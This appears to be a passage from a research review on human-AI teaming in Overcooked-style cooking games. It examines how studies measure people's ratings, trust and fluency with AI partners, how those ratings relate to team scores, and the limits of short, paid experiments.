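The researchers traced some failures to which parts of the instructions the models attended to. Two Qwen models correctly requested help more often when they gave more weight to the collaboration rules, and failed more often when they focused on the recipe. Shifting their attention towards the pattern in successful cases improved performance on previously failed cases by 35% to 64%, with little effect on the successful ones.

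Five pairs of people also did the tasks, with ten seconds per timestep to think and communicate. They performed well at every level. Each pair did 12 tasks and could learn from the earlier ones, which may explain part of their advantage. No one played with a model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would work with people.

Later work changed how much cooperation the kitchen requires. *Theory of Scene* (2026) opened every station to both agents, gave them both the recipe, and removed the requests. Every method then delivered a dish in almost every episode, so the researchers compared them by dishes delivered per episode. *Beyond Task Success*, another follow-up, added kitchens that one agent could manage alone. It found that teams with high success rates often repeated work or left requests unanswered, and that results depended strongly on which model played which role.

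### Why research teams choose or reject cooking games

Sonalysts, a company planning research on military teams of people and AI, considered building its own testbed until several people it surveyed suggested looking at existing ones. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) describe the search in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*. They wanted adjustable difficulty, records of how teams work as well as their results, and at least four team members, with people or agents able to fill any role. They cared less about whether the task looked military, so they could consider cooking tasks.

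They also wanted a high level of interdependence, and describe several degrees of it. Team members may work separately, pass work in one direction as on an assembly line, pass it back and forth, or solve problems together as a group. On this scale, the ingredients for baked pumpkin soup pass in one direction, from Alice to Bob, while their discussion goes both ways.

Commercial games are polished, and many have large communities of players who can help extend them. Games that are quick to learn also let researchers test more people, with less noise from beginners' mistakes. Bishop and colleagues used *Overcooked! 2* partly because it is inexpensive and enjoyable to play. But Asiala and colleagues rejected the unmodified game because researchers can't change it or connect an AI agent to it.

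Sonalysts then looked at five research games inspired by *Overcooked*. The code for the 2019 onion-soup game is freely available and its five layouts vary the coordination required, but it appeared to support only two players. An apple-juice game also appeared to support only two, and it seemed to have just one kitchen and no way to vary the difficulty. Wang and colleagues had run their kitchens with three agents, one fewer than Sonalysts wanted.

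## How people experience their AI partners

People can make up for a clumsy partner by walking around it or doing its share of the work. The team's score then stays fairly high, even if the person found the game frustrating. Many Overcooked studies therefore also ask participants what they thought of each agent, or look for signs of friction in the recorded games.

### What researchers ask and what they count

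A pairwise preference is the simplest measure. The participant plays with two partners, then reports which one they preferred and how strongly. Participants don't have to decide what counts as a 4 out of 5, but they may prefer one partner while disliking both. A ranking extends the comparison to a larger set of agents. Rating each agent separately also shows whether people were satisfied with any of them. Some people rate more generously than others, so the fairest test compares the same person's ratings of different agents.

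| Study | People | What they answered | Play behind each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | Which of their last two partners they preferred, on a five-point scale | One game with each |
| Yu and colleagues | 60 | A ranking of four agents by how much they helped | Free play without a time limit |
| The study of GAMMA | 80 | Five-point questions on coordination, adaptation, human-likeness and frustration | One game |
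| Kang and colleagues | 40 | One seven-point item on coordination | One game |
| *Beyond Partner Diversity* | 30 | Five-point statements on fluency, trust, satisfaction and work balance | Three games |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Five-point questions, including adaptation, frustration and interference | One game |

Researchers can study fluency, or how smoothly partners mesh their actions, through recordings as well as by asking players. Kang and colleagues counted collisions, or moves that failed because the other player was in the way, and divided them by the number of soups delivered. The result therefore depends on a team's productivity as well as how often its players collide. With 12 collisions, a team that delivers six soups gets a 2, and one that delivers three gets a 4. The average also covers all five original kitchens. Counters keep the players apart in two of them, Forced Coordination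 and Asymmetric Advantages, so any difference between agents must come from the other three.

Studies of robots often track how long each partner is idle and how much of the time both are active. Idle time is hard to interpret in Overcooked, because a cook who stands still may be waiting for a soup, thinking, or blocked by the other player. If a person stands still for 120 timesteps and spends 60 of them waiting for a pot to finish, at most 60 could be caused by the partner.

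### Higher scores usually bring better ratings

In the study by Kang and colleagues, 40 participants each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of the five original kitchens. Participants did not know which method had produced their partner, and the researchers balanced the order of the agents. After every game, participants rated the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team" from 1 to 7.

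The agent trained with state blocking scored highest in every kitchen. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest average rating. Both results were significant (p < .01), but the paper shows the averages only in a chart, so it is hard to judge how much smoother the games felt.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. Participants rated CECP, which had the highest average return, as more adaptive, less frustrating, and less likely to get in their way than the five other agents, even though CECP had never trained in either of the two kitchens and four of the others had.

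In the GAMMA study, too, people mostly gave higher ratings to agents that scored higher. The highest-scoring agent, which had learned from both simulated and human games, received good ratings for coordination in both kitchens.

It is unclear how much information these ratings add to the scores. Someone who has just helped deliver eight soups will probably agree that the team coordinated well, even if they did most of the adjusting. Questions about frustration or interference are more specific, since a person can deliver many soups and still be annoyed by a partner who kept getting in the way. Comparing ratings only between games with the same number of deliveries could help separate how people experienced their partner from how well the team scored.

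Strouse and colleagues found that people preferred Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) to every other agent, but how strongly they preferred it did not always match the difference in deliveries. The table lists t-values, which are larger when the evidence of a difference is stronger.

| FCP compared with | Deliveries: t | Preference: t | Preference: p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-aware agent | 7.8 | 2.0 | .047 |
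| Population play | 8.2 | 2.5 | .011 |
| Self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 | < .001 |
| FCP without checkpoints | 14.4 | 3.0 | .003 |

The preference values are lower partly because they rest on fewer observations. Each person gave ten preferences, for a total of roughly 100 per pair of agents, while each kind of agent played about 456 games.

Even allowing for this, people's preference for FCP over the human-aware agent is narrow. If the scores and answers roughly follow bell curves, the results imply that FCP would deliver more soups than the human-aware agent in about 64% of paired games, and that people would prefer it in about 58% of comparisons. The preference has a p-value of .047, so a few different answers could have made it non-significant. FCP was the most consistently preferred agent across the layouts, but people sometimes favoured another agent in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination.

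### When liking and score part ways

In the same study, teams with the human-aware agent and teams with the population-play agent did not differ significantly in deliveries, but people preferred the human-aware agent (t = 3.1, p = .003). It had trained with a clone of human players, so it may have moved in ways that people found easier to work with, though the study did not test this explanation.

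The table above also shows that removing the checkpoints from FCP's training pool reduced deliveries at least as much as replacing FCP with a self-play agent. The drop was about 0.95 standard deviations of single-game scores, compared with 0.8 for self-play. Yet people preferred full FCP less strongly over the version without checkpoints than over the self-play agent. They apparently disliked something about the self-play agent besides the lower number of deliveries.

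Yu and colleagues asked volunteers for their opinions of the agents before the games in which the score mattered. The 12 volunteers assigned to each layout first played with four agents for as long as they liked, to explore how each one behaved. They then commented on the agents and ranked them by how helpful they had been.

For each pair of agents, the researchers calculated

preference for A over B = (N_A − N_B) / N,

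where N_A is the number of people who ranked A higher, N_B the number who ranked B higher, and N the total. If eight of 12 people put A first and four put B first, the preference is 0.33. One person changing their mind would move it by 0.17. With 12 people, a simple sign test needs at least a 10–2 split, or a preference of 0.67, to reach significance on a single layout.

In Distant Tomato, where onion soup is the faster way to score, participants commonly agreed that the Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) agent was the best partner. But in the later scored games, when people preferred onions, its average return was close to those of the other three agents. The two results are compatible because people could try making tomato soup during free play, and only the HSP agent helped them do it.

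In the Coordination Ring kitchen, volunteers complained most about players blocking each other, and Yu and colleagues report that HSP was the only agent that made way. Even so, people ranked Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) above HSP there, and the two agents later earned almost equal scores. Either giving way was not enough to make people prefer HSP, or the difference in ranking arose by chance in a group of 12.

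In the GAMMA study, higher ratings also did not always go with higher scores. In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent trained with a generative model of human games scored about 8 points less than the one trained with an ordinary clone, but people rated its coordination more positively. In Counter Circuit, people rated the CoMeDi agent highly, although it scored about 19 points less than MEP.

Agents trained by self-play across many kitchens also received better ratings than their scores would suggest, perhaps because they gave way so readily. A person can enjoy a partner who always steps aside, even if the team delivers fewer soups because nobody corrects the plan. Both the rating and the score are valid in that case, so a designer has to decide which matters more for the task.

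### Working alongside a second person

Nearly all the ratings so far come from games with one person and one agent. *Beyond Partner Diversity* includes teams of two people and one agent, so participants could answer questions about a human and a machine teammate in the same games.

The study tested Influence-Based Team Steering, a method that begins with a pool of simulated teams. A network learns to recognise which of those teams a game most resembles. During training, the agent earns a bonus when the game starts to resemble a high-scoring team's play. The agent is meant to nudge its teammates towards a good way of working as well as adapt to them. The paper warns that such an agent could also disrupt coordination between the people in a team, or push them towards efficient habits they dislike.

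Ten of the 30 participants played alone with an agent, and the other 20 formed ten pairs. Each person or pair played nine games, one with each of three agents (the new one, MEP and GAMMA) in each of three kitchens. The kitchens were Forced Coordination, Asymmetric Advantages and Pipeline, where an onion has to go through more steps before it reaches a pot. The game did not advance until everyone had chosen an action, so an agent could not outpace its human teammates.

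The new agent had a significant lead in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size:

| Kitchen and team | New agent | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

The scores look high because this version also gives points for filling pots and collecting soup. In Pipeline, all ten people must have scored higher with the new agent than with GAMMA, since the test used cannot otherwise produce a p-value as low as the reported .0039 from ten paired scores.

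Participants filled in a questionnaire after three games with each agent. The fluency items come from Guy Hoffman's 2019 work on evaluating fluency in human-robot collaboration, with changes to suit the game. Participants judged whether they had worked fluently with the AI and felt in step with it. They also judged whether their teammates were reliable and predictable, whether they felt comfortable depending on those teammates, and whether they had to carry the team.

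People generally rated the new agent more favourably than MEP and GAMMA on several of the four dimensions. This evidence is weaker than the scores, because the paper describes the ratings only in general terms. Each questionnaire also covers three kitchens, so the answers cannot show whether people liked the agent more in the kitchen where it helped them most.

In the three-player teams, participants trusted all the AI agents less than their human teammates. The researchers conclude that better performance alone will not close this gap. They may be right, but the comparison was not a fair test of how the agents played. Participants knew who was human, and 28 of the 30 attended in person. The researchers banned talking but did not control other signals, so two people could exchange a glance or a nod while the agent could not. A group in which nobody knew which teammate was human would show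 how much of the gap comes from the machine's behaviour and how much from knowing it is a machine.

The two members of each pair rated the same games, so their answers are not independent. The trust result comes from ten teams, and the effect could easily be larger or smaller in a bigger study.

### What people ask of a partner

Participants' comments help explain the ratings, though researchers choose which ones to publish. Participants most often complain about getting stuck. One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues noticed that some partners moved around them, while others stayed stuck until the participant gave way.

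Yu and colleagues report that in Coordination Ring, the FCP and TrajDiv agents tended to fetch a dish as soon as one pot was full and wait beside the pot. They did not move when the person wanted to pass, and they did not try the other way round the loop when the person blocked their way to the dishes.

People also like partners that respond to what they do. In the GAMMA study, one person began leaving onions on the central table to save walking, and was pleased when the agent started to do the same, thinking it had learned from them. The agent's network did not change during the game, but it had a memory and could react to earlier moves. It might also have passed onions anyway. A rating of adaptation therefore measures whether people felt that the agent adapted. Researchers could check whether it did by comparing how it behaves with different people.

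Participants also valued predictability. Those in the GAMMA study criticised agents that moved onions around for no obvious reason or skipped cooking steps, and praised ones whose actions seemed logical. One participant in Strouse and colleagues' study liked partners that picked a role and kept to it, because that left the other role free.

Adaptation and predictability can conflict. If two players meet in a corridor and both change direction, they still block each other. A partner that keeps adjusting is hard to plan around. If it never adjusts, it is easy to predict, but the person may have to do all the avoiding. The comments suggest that people want an agent to notice their choice early and then stick to a role that fits it.

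Predictability may help the agent too. Zhang and colleagues found that CECP predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately in games with higher scores. They think skilled players are easier to predict. The correlation cannot show whether better predictions helped the team, since a good player would raise the score and move more predictably in any case.

Speed affects whether people feel useful. In preliminary trials, Yu and colleagues found that people felt uncomfortable with a much faster agent because they could contribute little to the score. The researchers therefore made each agent wait seven timesteps before every action. In Strouse and colleagues' study, one participant who moved more slowly than the agents preferred partners that would accept the tomatoes and plates the participant handed over. An agent that does everything itself may score well but leave the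 person with nothing worthwhile to do.

The CoGrid study found that people with an AI partner shifted towards delivering soups, which may suit them. The participant who liked partners with a fixed role gave this division as an example, with the agent filling the pot and the person serving. But people may also end up delivering because the agent always reaches the onions first. Both cases look the same in a count of deliveries, so researchers need to ask people whether they chose the job.

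### First impressions from short, paid games

Most participants spend only a few minutes with each agent. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, sessions took about 31 minutes, and people played an average of four one-minute games with each of the five kinds of agent. Kang and colleagues' participants played with each method for five minutes, one minute in each kitchen. Games in *Beyond Partner Diversity* paused until people acted, so they lasted three to six minutes, and participants spent perhaps 9 to 18 minutes with each agent.

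Kang and colleagues trained five copies of each agent from different random seeds and drew from them for the games, so people may not have played with the same partner twice. A participant who learned one copy's habits could find that the next copy behaved differently. This is a sound way to evaluate a training method for zero-shot coordination, but it means the ratings reflect first impressions. They don't measure whether people would come to trust a partner they worked with every day, or grow tired of correcting the same mistake.

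Experience with the game also affects what people want. More than 90% of Yu and colleagues' volunteers had never played Overcooked, and about half of those in the GAMMA study called themselves novices. A beginner may be grateful for an agent that makes most of the soup, while a skilled player may find that it gets in the way. An average rating combines both views. The participants were often young as well, aged 18 to 30 in Yu and colleagues' study and 20 to 35 in *Beyond Partner Diversity*.

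Payment gives people another reason to like a high-scoring partner. Strouse and colleagues paid participants $4.00 for taking part, plus a bonus for each soup delivered. The bonus made up more than 60% of a typical participant's pay, so a partner that wasted time also cost them money. Participants needed at least 20 previously approved studies and an approval rate of 95% or more, so they were probably used to following instructions and working for a bonus. Yu and colleagues' volunteers ranked their partners after playing with no target. This difference alone could lead the first group to put more value on efficiency and the second to put more value on an agent that went along with their ideas.

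The stakes were low in every study. A bad partner spoiled a few minutes of a game and perhaps cost the participant a little money. Participants' stated trust in an agent during the game is therefore a poor guide to whether they would rely on it when a mistake could hurt someone.
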